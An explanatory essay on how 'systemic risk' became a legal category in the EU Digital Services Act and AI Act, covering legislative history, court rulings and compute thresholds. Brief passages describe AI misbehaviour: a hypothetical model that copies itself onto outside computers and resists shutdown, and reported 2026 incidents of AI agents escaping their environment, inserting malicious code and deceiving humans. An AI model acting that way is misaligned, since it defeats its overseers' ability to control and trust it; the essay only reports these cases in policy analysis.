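# Systemic risk in EU digital law: how one legal category came to cover fundamental rights and catastrophic AI harm

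## The two laws and the two kinds of concern

"Systemic risk" is a legal term in two European Union laws on digital technology: the Digital Services Act of 2022, which governs online platforms, and the AI Act of 2024. The AI Act uses the term in its rules for the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Companies that offer these models in the EU must look for systemic risks in them and reduce those risks. A GPAI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks and be built into many products.

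The term "systemic risk" covers an odd mixture of harms. In one sentence, *Recital 110* of the AI Act's preamble, in the European Commission's edition, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", self-replicating models, chemical and biological weapons, and "harmful bias and discrimination". That list would include a model that marks down women when employers use it to sort job applications, as well as one that copies itself onto outside computers and carries on with its task after its developer has tried to shut it down.

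It isn't obvious that these belong together. A rejected applicant is a particular person with a kind of claim that courts have heard for decades. Courts have almost no experience with a model that humans can no longer switch off, and the worst cases would leave nobody in a position to sue. Even the Commission, the EU's executive, has described the category in different ways. Its questions and answers from early 2025, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, gave two examples of systemic risk: easier development of chemical or biological weapons, and trouble controlling autonomous models. In the summer of 2026, its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* put threats to fundamental rights in the same sentence as weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The earlier document gave only examples and didn't rule out discrimination,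 but someone who read nothing else would think systemic risk meant catastrophe.

### Some terms of EU law

Both laws are EU regulations, which apply directly in every member state without national legislation. A regulation opens with numbered recitals, which give the lawmakers' reasons, followed by articles, which create the legal duties. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but recitals do not create duties. So the list in Recital 110 is evidence of what the lawmakers meant by systemic risk, while the legal definition is in Article 3.

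Fundamental rights are the basic protections that every person has against the abuse of power. The EU lists them in its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has been binding since 2009. The Charter protects rights including life, human dignity, privacy, personal data, free expression and equal treatment, and it gives anyone whose rights under EU law are violated the right to go to court. A law may limit most of these rights if the limit is necessary and proportionate. The Charter binds the EU's own institutions, and the member states when they apply EU law, but it generally does not bind private companies directly. Statutes like the Digital Services Act and the AI Act therefore matter to people who care about rights, partly because they turn some of the Charter's protections into duties for companies.

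The Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member state governments, amend and adopt them. The Commission also enforces some of these laws. For GPAI models, it does so through the AI Office, which is part of its administration. According to the Commission's *European AI Office* page, the Office can evaluate models, demand information and corrective measures from the companies behind them, and apply sanctions. It is small for the job. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the Commission told a member of Parliament the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Politis's *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for how the most advanced models handle risks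 such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two units during 2027.

### What each law regulates

The Digital Services Act regulates companies that carry or organise other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces, hosting services and search engines. Its heaviest duties fall on very large platforms, meaning online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. The law lists areas of systemic risk but doesn't define the term. CMPF, a media-freedom research centre at the European University Institute, sums up these areas in four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and a last group that includes gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors.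 All four concern what happens to people and societies when a platform spreads or hides material.

The AI Act regulates the technology itself, as something that companies place on the EU market. Most of its duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Its method comes from product safety law, which governs goods such as machinery and toys. The maker checks a product before sale, and an authority can order it off the market. CMPF points out that the Act protects fundamental rights this way too. As a result, the Act lists very different kinds of harm together, and not only in Recital 110. In the European Commission's edition of *Article 3*, a "serious incident" can be a person's death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of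 EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

### Four classes for systems, separate rules for models

The Act sorts AI systems, meaning finished applications that people use, into four classes of risk. The first class is banned practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, since 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The second class is high-risk systems, which include AI for exam scoring, credit decisions, recruitment and border control. Their providers must manage risks, keep logs, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. The third class, which includes chatbots and deepfakes, is subject to disclosure duties. The fourth class covers all other systems and carries no obligations under the Act.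 According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Commission estimated when preparing its proposal that 85% of AI systems would fall into this class.

A system's class depends mainly on its use. In the European Commission's *Employment* guidance, a tool that scores and ranks candidates is high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking, because it could downgrade or exclude people of one gender or people with disabilities. A tool that only schedules interviews is exempt. A tool that helps an applicant adapt a CV to a vacancy falls outside the high-risk recruitment category altogether, because the applicant controls it.

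One GPAI model could run all three of those tools, so classifying by use does not work for models. The model's provider has no single purpose in mind for it and may never learn what other companies do with it. The lawmakers therefore wrote separate rules for models. *Recital 97*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a model as an essential component of an AI system but not a system on its own. It becomes one when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. The European Commission explains that the rules for systems depend on the context of use, whereas the rules for GPAI models apply whatever the model's eventual use. A company that builds its own model into its own product has to follow both sets.

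Every GPAI provider has to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The top tier is GPAI models with systemic risk, which only a handful of companies were developing in early 2025. Providers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

Discrimination in hiring can thus come up at two levels of the same law. If one employer's ranking tool treats women badly, the rules for high-risk systems apply. If the bias is in the model and passes into hundreds of tools from different companies, each toolmaker may be unable to see or repair it, and the case for calling the risk systemic seems much stronger. It can be hard to tell which level is at fault, because a biased ranking might come from the model's training, from the instructions and data the toolmaker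 added, or from the interaction between them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, found that the ambiguous boundary between model and system makes it difficult to determine who has which obligations.

### Two traditions

Concern about discrimination by AI comes largely from digital-rights law and advocacy, a tradition that includes data-protection lawyers, equality bodies, regulators, and campaign groups such as the Brussels-based network European Digital Rights. They tend to start from a harm that has already happened to somebody. In the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, a standard example, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and used a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in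 January 2021. Because there were identifiable victims and the institution responsible had broken the law, legal remedies such as complaints, fines, and compensation were possible. Digital-rights groups also want prevention, and they campaigned for the AI Act to ban some practices outright, such as facial recognition in public places. But they usually argue for a ban on the grounds that the practice violates rights wherever it is used, and they can normally cite a case where it has been used.

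AI safety developed mostly among computer scientists and philosophers, and later inside AI companies and at organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit. Its main concern is catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large and possibly irreversible harm. Someone might use a model to make a weapon that kills on a mass scale, or humans might lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is known as loss of control. Some of these harms have no precedent, so researchers cannot estimate their frequency from past cases. Instead, they test what models can do, run experiments on how models behave under pressure, and argue from the results. Compensation cannot undo an irreversible disaster, so people in this tradition want safeguards in place before a company releases a model, or in some cases before it finishes training one.

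Recent events have made the usual shorthand for the difference, "present harms against future harms", less accurate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, relayed a POLITICO report on a speech by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. She pointed to AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived humans during the summer of 2026. These incidents do not amount to a lasting loss of human control, but regulators now have incidents to investigate, whereas earlier discussions relied much more on thought experiments.

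The best-known dispute between the traditions began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose earlier paper on the dangers of language models the letter had cited, replied within days. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Other critics added that talk of extinction benefits AI companies by making their products sound powerful. The usual answer from the AI safety side is that a small chance of an enormous harm can deserve as much attention as a smaller harm that is certain, and that a law that depends on proof of catastrophe will come too late to prevent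 it. People who accept both arguments could still disagree about how to divide the AI Office's few dozen specialists between work on bias and work on biological weapons.

The two sides often wanted the same thing from the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for rules on general-purpose models while lawmakers were still working on the Act. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that usually studies corporate power and discrimination, published a brief against leaving such models out of the Act, and Gebru was among the signatories. Neither side trusts companies to assess their own products, and both tend to favour documentation and outside scrutiny. Both traditions are also concerned with some of the same harms, such as large-scale manipulation of voters, and some people belong to both.

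### Dates, 2020 to 2026

European Sources Online records the AI Act's passage through the EU institutions, and the European Commission gives the dates when the Act's parts begin to apply. The table adds the main steps for the Digital Services Act and the date of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that GPAI providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's date comes from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, and the date of the AI Office's first formal requests to GPAI providers comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

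| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2020 | Commission proposes the Digital Services Act |
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 19 October 2022 | Parliament and Council sign the Digital Services Act |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its position on the AI Act |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach an informal agreement |
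| 24 January 2024 | Commission sets up the AI Office |
| 17 February 2024 | Digital Services Act applies in full |
| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | Parliament, then Council, formally approve the AI Act |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans apply |
| 10 July 2025 | Code of Practice comes out |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers apply |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and Council sign the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act |
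| 2 August 2026 | AI Office gains its enforcement powers over GPAI providers |
| 24 August 2026 | AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |

The amendments of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were already due to start later than the duties of GPAI providers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards, unprepared national authorities and a heavier compliance burden than expected. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. The provider of an advanced model has therefore had to assess systemic risks since August 2025, while the provider of a CV-ranking tool has another year before its high-risk duties begin. In the meantime, a rejected applicant can rely on older equality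 and data-protection law.

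## Systemic risk in the Digital Services Act

"Systemic risk" was a term of EU financial law for about a decade before lawmakers applied it to online platforms. In finance it means the danger that one institution's failure spreads to connected institutions and brings down much of the system. After the 2008 crisis, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board to watch for this danger across banks, insurers and markets. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), which created the Board, defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy". In 2019 the EU amended the definition to cover harm to the economies of individual member states.

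Suppose Bank A fails while it owes €10 billion to Bank B, and Bank B recovers only €4 billion. Bank B has €5 billion of capital to absorb losses, so the €6 billion loss bankrupts it too. Bank C lent nothing to Bank A, but it lent to Bank B and now has to sell bonds quickly to raise cash. The sale pushes bond prices down, causing losses for every other bank that holds the same bonds. Banks that are short of capital stop lending, and a factory that has no dealings with Bank A can't pay its suppliers. The 2010 regulation names three criteria for judging how much an institution matters to the system: its size, how easily others could take over its services, and how closely it is linked to the rest. In this example, the losses spread mainly through the links between banks. If Bank A had owed the €10 billion to thousands of small savers instead, they would have suffered badly, but Bank B would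 probably have survived.

Under the Digital Services Act, a social network can pose a systemic risk even when it is profitable and works exactly as its engineers intended. For example, its recommender system, the software that decides what each user sees, may show teenagers videos about extreme dieting. The Act protects users and society from what happens on the platform, whereas financial supervisors protect the financial system and, through it, the wider economy. A platform's bankruptcy is therefore of little concern under the Act, although a bank's would be an obvious worry for financial supervisors.

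So lawmakers could not simply reuse the financial definition, and they did not write a new one. Companies and courts have to infer what "systemic" means from the Act's list of risks and some hints in the recitals.

### What platforms have to do

The duties are in Articles 34 to 43 and apply only to very large platforms. The final text, published by the Council of the European Union, sets the threshold at 45 million monthly users, averaged over six months, which is about 10% of the EU's population. Anyone who views the content counts as a user, even without an account. The Commission designates each service that reaches the threshold, and the duties begin four months after it notifies the company. A forum with two million users has none of these duties, even if it has far more illegal content per user than Facebook. It only has to follow the Act's general rules, such as those on handling complaints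 about illegal posts.

Article 34 requires the company to look for "any systemic risks in the Union" that come from the design, functioning or use of its service. The assessment must include the Act's four groups of risk, lettered (a) to (d). Group (a) is illegal content, and the examples in the recitals include child sexual abuse material, illegal hate speech, and sales of counterfeit goods and illegally traded animals. Group (b) is fundamental rights, and the article lists human dignity, private life, data protection, free expression and media pluralism, non-discrimination, the rights of the child, and consumer protection. Group (c) includes elections, and group (d) includes serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

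Harm to fundamental rights is therefore a systemic risk in its own right under the Act. If a platform's advertising system shows well-paid jobs mostly to men, the company has to assess the risk of discrimination, even though no user has posted anything unlawful. Group (b) is also extremely broad, covering "any actual or foreseeable negative effects for the exercise of fundamental rights". Taken literally, that would include a moderator deleting one holiday photo by mistake. The word "systemic" has to exclude such cases, which is difficult because nobody has defined it.

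According to the recitals, companies should weigh how severe and how probable a harm is, for example by asking whether it could affect many people, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. Article 34 requires them to look for risks in their recommender systems, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and use of data, and to consider deliberate manipulation of the service and differences between regions and languages. They must carry out the assessment at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

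Under Article 35, the company has to reduce the risks it has found with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". It might change its recommender, hire moderators who speak more languages, stop paying advertising revenue on certain content or introduce age checks. Fundamental rights also limit what the company may do, because it has to consider how each measure affects them, especially free expression. A filter that catches more hate speech will usually catch some lawful speech as well, and the Act does not specify how much of one a company may accept for the sake of the other. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, finds no sign that companies have to reduce every risk they identify. They choose which risks to address and how, under the Commission's supervision.

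Every year the company pays an outside auditor to check its compliance. To limit conflicts of interest, the Act bars auditors who have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and it bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations. It can reject them if it gives reasons and describes what it has done instead. The company must send the assessments and audits to the Commission and the national regulator, and publish them.

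The Commission makes the final decision, subject to the courts. It can investigate a company and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, as Griffin (2025) notes in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*. Griffin is sceptical of the whole arrangement, mainly because the company makes the first judgement about what counts as a risk and how serious it is. Regulators and auditors then respond to the company's own description of the problem. The fines give companies a reason to take the work seriously, but a fine is hard to justify when the duty is as vague as "diligently" assessing harm to civic discourse.

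### One post, a recommender and an election

Three cases could arise on the same very large platform. In the first, a user posts a racist insult that is illegal where it appears, and 300 people see it. In the second, insults of this kind keep people scrolling, so the platform's recommender starts to show them to several million users a week. In the third, somebody uses 20,000 fake accounts before a national election to share false stories about a candidate until the platform lists the stories as trending.

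Under Article 34, a company has to assess the chance that illegal posts will spread widely on its platform. A single illegal post isn't a systemic risk if it reaches few people and the platform's design did nothing to make it worse. It may still hurt the person it is aimed at very badly, and that person can report it to the platform or go to the police. The post might count as a systemic risk if its author had 50 million followers, since the recitals mention accounts with an especially wide reach as one way illegal content becomes a significant systemic risk.

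The recommender is the clearest case of the three. The harm comes from the design of the service, reaches millions of people, and continues until the software is changed. The harm falls under illegal content and probably also under non-discrimination. If the posts were nasty but lawful, the company would still have to look at them, because under the recitals it should also consider lawful content that contributes to a systemic risk. Changing the recommender could stop most of the spread, while deleting the posts one at a time would achieve very little.

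The fake accounts are also a systemic risk, even though outsiders are to blame and many of their posts may be lawful, because Article 34 covers the use and manipulation of a service as well as its design. Its list of risks includes effects on elections, which are difficult to repeat. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok, and the election had to be repeated. The Commission opened an investigation of TikTok within two weeks of the ruling.

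A campaign aimed at Malta, which has about 0.1% of the EU's population, would be a harder case. If a systemic risk has to affect a large part of the EU's population, an attack on a Maltese election seems too small to count. That would be strange, because Article 34 requires companies to take account of risks specific to one member state. The better reading is probably that the company should assess the general weakness that makes such campaigns possible, since the same 20,000 accounts could be used against a German election next. However, the text of the Act does not settle the point.

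### The first reports

In November 2024, companies including TikTok, Amazon and Meta published their first risk assessments and audits. They had carried out the earliest of these assessments in the summer of 2023, more than a year before the public could read them.

In March 2025, a coalition of civil society groups coordinated by the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology responded to the companies' reports. It found that the companies had written a lot about what users post and much less about risks from their own design choices, such as recommenders that maximise time spent on the service. The reports also contained little data for outsiders to check whether the countermeasures worked, and little evidence that the companies had consulted the groups most at risk. The coalition's members campaign for strict enforcement, so they were likely to be critical. But their complaint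 about data doesn't depend on their politics, and the regulators ran into a similar problem.

The Act also requires a yearly EU-level report on the most prominent and recurrent risks. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, prepares it with the Commission. The first edition came out on 18 November 2025. A summary by Poland's communications regulator UKE, *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, mentions child sexual abuse material, dangerous or counterfeit products such as toys and explosives, and the addictive side of social media. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, highlights reports from companies and outside groups that recommenders can promote harmful content because it holds people's attention. Automated moderation appeared as both a remedy and a source of risk, since it removes illegal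 material but makes mistakes that companies can't always explain.

Scott also reads the report as a political document. The US government had been calling the Act a form of censorship, and the regulators replied, in effect, that companies also threaten free speech when they delete too much. This reading seems fair, though the regulators' point is also correct about the Act, which treats free expression as one of the interests at risk. Scott's more damaging observation is that regulators still depended on the companies to flag potential problems. The regulators expected this to improve as researchers gained access to platform data.

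The second edition, by the European Board for Digital Services (2026), came out on 1 July 2026 and drew on published assessments for 23 platforms and two search engines. It concentrates on risks to children, including grooming, addictive design and sexual deepfakes of minors. Its chapter on fundamental rights has separate parts on free expression, non-discrimination, children's rights, consumer protection and privacy. The Act requires these yearly reports to identify best practices for reducing the risks, but for the second year running the Board described companies' practices without calling any of them best or even good. It also said the report was neither guidance nor an assessment of anyone's compliance. Companies can therefore learn from the two editions what their competitors are doing, but not how much they must do to comply.

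### Amazon and Zalando in court

The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, gave the first substantial ruling on what "systemic" means in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* on 19 November 2025. Amazon, which wanted to return to the financial definition, challenged the designation of its online store as a very large platform. It did not dispute the number of users but argued that the threshold rule violated several of its fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, partly because the rule imposed expensive duties to reduce risks that a shop does not create.

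Amazon argued that banks pose systemic risks because they are connected and form a system, but that online marketplaces can't, because they do not depend on one another and trouble at one does not spread to others. The judges answered that the Act aims to reduce systemic risks "to society as a whole", in so far as these "could affect a significant part of the population" of the EU, rather than risks that arise because marketplaces belong to a system. A single marketplace with no links to any other can therefore pose a systemic risk if it exposes enough people to dangerous goods.

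Amazon also said that adverts and customer comments on its store are mostly about products and have little to do with elections or children's rights. But its own rules for advertisers prohibit political campaigning, religious advocacy, discriminatory content and pictures of children in danger, for instance cycling without helmets. The judges took these rules as evidence that people could use the store to spread such material.

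Amazon and a German e-commerce association further argued that lawmakers should have assessed each service's characteristics instead of counting its users. The Commission had considered and rejected this approach when drafting the Act because case-by-case decisions would be slower, costlier and less predictable. The judges accepted that reasoning. EU courts give lawmakers wide discretion over complex economic and social choices, so the judges would have intervened only if the rule had been "manifestly inappropriate", not merely because a better one was available. The ruling therefore establishes that lawmakers were entitled to treat very large marketplaces as possible sources of systemic risk, without determining how much risk Amazon's store creates.

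An earlier case shows how blunt the threshold can be. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own stock and also lets other sellers use its site, and only the second activity makes it an online platform under the Act. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), the company estimated its relevant users at about 30 million, based on the other sellers' share of sales. But it could not tell which of its 83 million users had seen those sellers' products, so the General Court allowed the Commission to count all of them. In a statement quoted by Courthouse News, Zalando said that its "highly curated" business posed no systemic risk and that it would appeal. Even if Zalando was right about the risk, it would still have been designated, because designation depends on the number of users. The company has to assess its own risks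 afterwards.

Legal scholars interpret the Amazon ruling somewhat differently. Palumbo, in *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, concludes that the judges rejected the comparison with finance, and that scale and impact now decide whether a risk is systemic. Connections between platforms matter only if they increase either one. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, accepts that connections are no longer part of the definition, but argues that the method of supervision still resembles banking law. In both, a few firms have heavier duties because of their size, they must act before harm occurs, and courts give lawmakers wide discretion. The two positions are mostly compatible, since Palumbo mainly discusses what “systemic” means and Stanescu how the supervision works.

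They do disagree about whether the list in Article 34 is complete. The article requires companies to assess "any" systemic risks and says that the assessment "shall include" the four groups, which suggests that there could be others. Palumbo took that view in the journal article, which was finished before the ruling, but afterwards saw signs that the list is closed, because the judges referred only to the risks on it. Stanescu replies that those were the risks at issue in the case and that the judges did not decide the question. Stanescu's reading seems stronger, since nobody had asked the judges about a risk missing from the list. The disagreement may not matter much in practice. Griffin struggles to think of any widely discussed problem with platforms that could not be described in terms of fundamental rights, which are already on the list.

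### What lawmakers could reuse for AI

When EU lawmakers turned to general-purpose AI models, the Digital Services Act already contained a method of regulation they could use, including a numerical threshold that singles out a few companies for extra duties. Such a threshold is quick to apply and, as the Amazon case later confirmed, hard to overturn in court, even if it sometimes catches the wrong company. The number of users is a less obvious measure for a model than for a platform, though, because somebody could make a biological weapon with a model that has only a few thousand users, while the most widely used model might be too weak to help. Palumbo notes that the AI Act's criteria therefore include capabilities as well as reach, so a provider with few customers can still fall under the rules.

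Self-assessment under Commission supervision was even easier to transfer to AI. An AI company knows much more about its unreleased models than any regulator does, just as Meta knows more than regulators about its recommender system. The difficulty is also the same in both cases, because the company that describes the risk also has to pay for reducing it, and the public may see the description late and without the data behind it.

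The lawmakers could also reuse the wide list of protected interests, which already included both non-discrimination and public security. A biased hiring model would have been hard to call a systemic risk in the financial sense, since one unfair rejection does not cause the next the way one bank failure causes another. The Digital Services Act had dropped the requirement that harm spread in this way. If a risk is systemic because it could harm a large part of the population, both a bias that affects millions of job applicants and a weapon that kills thousands of people at once can qualify.

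## How the term entered the AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The Commission's AI Act proposal of April 2021 would have regulated uses of AI, such as recruitment and policing. It had no separate duties for companies that built models for others to use. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, points out that a recital only called for suppliers of "pre-trained models and data" to cooperate, as appropriate, with the makers of finished systems. This suited the AI of the time, because a company selling a tool that read X-rays, for example, would usually train or buy a model for that one task and could ask the supplier for whatever it needed to know.

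### Two sets of rules without systemic risk

The member states' position on general-purpose AI changed as the Council presidency rotated. Slovenia's text of November 2021 explicitly excluded it. France brought it back in May 2022, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that the French definition mentioned tasks such as image and speech recognition. The Czech presidency then brokered the Council's official position. SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that some of the requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems, but a later act would specify how. Kutterer notes that a provider could avoid the rules altogether by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use.

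Ministers adopted this position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the text predates the release: the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) is dated 25 November. The employers' federation BusinessEurope complained that even these modest rules defied "the logic of the risk-based approach". Governments made much the same complaint a year later.

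Parliament moved more slowly and had time to react to ChatGPT. It adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The text regulated "foundation models", a term that Stanford researchers had coined in 2021 for large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Every provider of such a model would have to identify and reduce the dangers it could foresee, whether to people's health, safety and fundamental rights or to democracy, the rule of law and the environment. It would also have to involve independent experts and document any risks it couldn't remove. Providers of models that generate content would have further duties, such as putting safeguards against illegal output in place and summarising the copyrighted training data.

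Neither text used systemic risk to classify models. Parliament's list already included most of the interests named in the final definition, but the duties applied to all foundation models, with no separate class for the most capable.

### October 2023: the term appears

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and had to reconcile these positions in the trilogue, the closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission. On 17 October it sent the other governments a note with a plan for foundation models, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). The note appears to be the earliest public text that applies "systemic risk" to AI models, though an unpublished Commission paper may have used the term earlier.

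In the note, the presidency gave examples of systemic risk but did not define it. It wanted more attention for models with particularly high or poorly understood capabilities because of "possible systemic risk". It mentioned deaths, widespread damage to public health, and harm to democracy through massive disinformation, but not discrimination. In a later passage on what the future AI Office should monitor, it listed harm to "health, safety and fundamental rights, as well as possible serious or systemic risks". So in October 2023, the presidency still listed harm to fundamental rights separately from systemic risk.

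The plan had three tiers:

- All foundation models would need documentation, testing against standard benchmarks, and information for the companies building on them.
- "Very capable" foundation models would also need testing by outside experts, independent compliance checks, and a system for assessing and reducing risks, including systemic ones.
- General-purpose systems "used at scale" would need outside testing and risk management too. The suggested trigger was 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users, with both numbers in square brackets because they were still open.

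The presidency wanted to assign models to the second tier by capability, but admitted that nobody yet had reliable tools for measuring it. It instead proposed a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps. A provider above the threshold could argue that its model wasn't very capable, and the AI Office could add a model below the threshold to the tier.

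On 24 October, European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, rejected the computing threshold, arguing that the number of operations "has no impact on the potential risk" of a model. This is too strong, since models trained with more computation had generally been more capable. Kutterer objects more convincingly that small models trained on more and better data were already outperforming larger ones, so any fixed threshold would become less accurate with time. The Forum wanted to sort models by openness instead. Companies that published their models and risk documentation would have no further duties, while closed models would face outside testing and audits. The Forum didn't object to the new term and included "possible systemic risks" in its own proposal for closed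 models.

### France, Germany and Italy object

After the trilogue of 24 October, a deal on tiers seemed close. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), Parliament had dropped its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models, and the stricter duties would fall mainly on leading providers, most of them non-European. In early November the presidency circulated more detailed drafts. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes one that gave the Commission exclusive power to enforce some duties and let it demand access to models. The top tier was now called "high-impact" foundation models.

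Several governments, including those of France and Germany, then opposed the tiers, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported before a meeting on 14 November. They wanted the law to follow the risk of an AI system in use rather than regulate the underlying model. France, Germany and Italy then proposed an alternative in a joint paper, which Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, quotes as calling for "mandatory self-regulation". Companies would follow codes of conduct, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU France Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* reports that there would be no sanctions at first. Penalties could come later, after systematic breaches and a proper analysis of what had gone wrong.

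Industrial policy was probably part of the reason. Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were the best-known European developers, and Mistral complained loudly about the cost of compliance. Neither had yet trained a model near the thresholds under discussion, but both hoped to compete with companies that had. The governments also had an argument of principle, which BusinessEurope had made in 2022. If the Act regulates dangerous uses, a model that nobody has yet put to use seems the wrong thing to regulate.

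An anonymous parliament official told the news site Euractiv, "This is a declaration of war." Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, was calmer. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI France Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* quotes him on the possible compromise of leaving the details to later acts, though "delegating is not the desired scenario". On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers and added codes of practice for models with systemic risks.

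### Eight days in the life of a definition

The public drafts first formally define systemic risk in a presidency note of 28 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which has the same title as the October note. A second version followed on 6 December, the day the final trilogue began, in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). Both limit systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, but they describe the harm very differently.

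| Text | Description of the harm | Fundamental rights named as part of systemic risk | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, October 2022 | "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on listed interests, plus illegal content | Yes | 45 million monthly users |
| Presidency note, 17 October 2023 | Examples: risk to life or public health at large, harm to democratic processes | No | Computation (no figure yet); for systems, 10,000 business users or 45 million end users |
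| Presidency draft, 28 November 2023 | "serious negative impact on products, capital and services and the society as a whole" | No | 10²⁶ operations; 10,000 business users |
| Compromise text, 6 December 2023 | "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on listed interests | Yes | 10²⁵ operations |
| AI Act as adopted, 2024 | Same phrase as on 6 December | Yes | 10²⁵ operations |

The November wording reads like internal-market law. Products, capital and services are close to what the EU treaties allow to move freely between member states, and "public policy and public health" are among the grounds on which a state may restrict that movement. Harm from a biased hiring model could perhaps have counted as harm to "society as a whole", but only through legal argument. Eight days later, the definition named fundamental rights, and its wording on harm had become almost identical to that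 of the Digital Services Act.

The accompanying recital changed even more. The December version has a long list of dangers, from weapons and self-replicating models to discrimination, which became Recital 110 with small changes. A recital on copyright in the same document is labelled "proposed by EP", meaning Parliament, but the definition has no label showing who added fundamental rights to it. Parliament is the most likely source, since its June text had protected fundamental rights against the risks of foundation models and the Council's rules had not dealt with models at all.

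The threshold also fell to a tenth of its November level. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well below the November threshold but just above the December one.

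The negotiators were in a hurry and left a cross-reference error in the classification rule. In November the rule had three points, (a) to (c), and the last let the AI Office add models with capabilities or impact equivalent to "points a) and b)". In December the drafters deleted the old point (b), on market reach, and relabelled (c) as (b), but forgot to change the cross-reference, so the new point (b), read literally, referred to itself.

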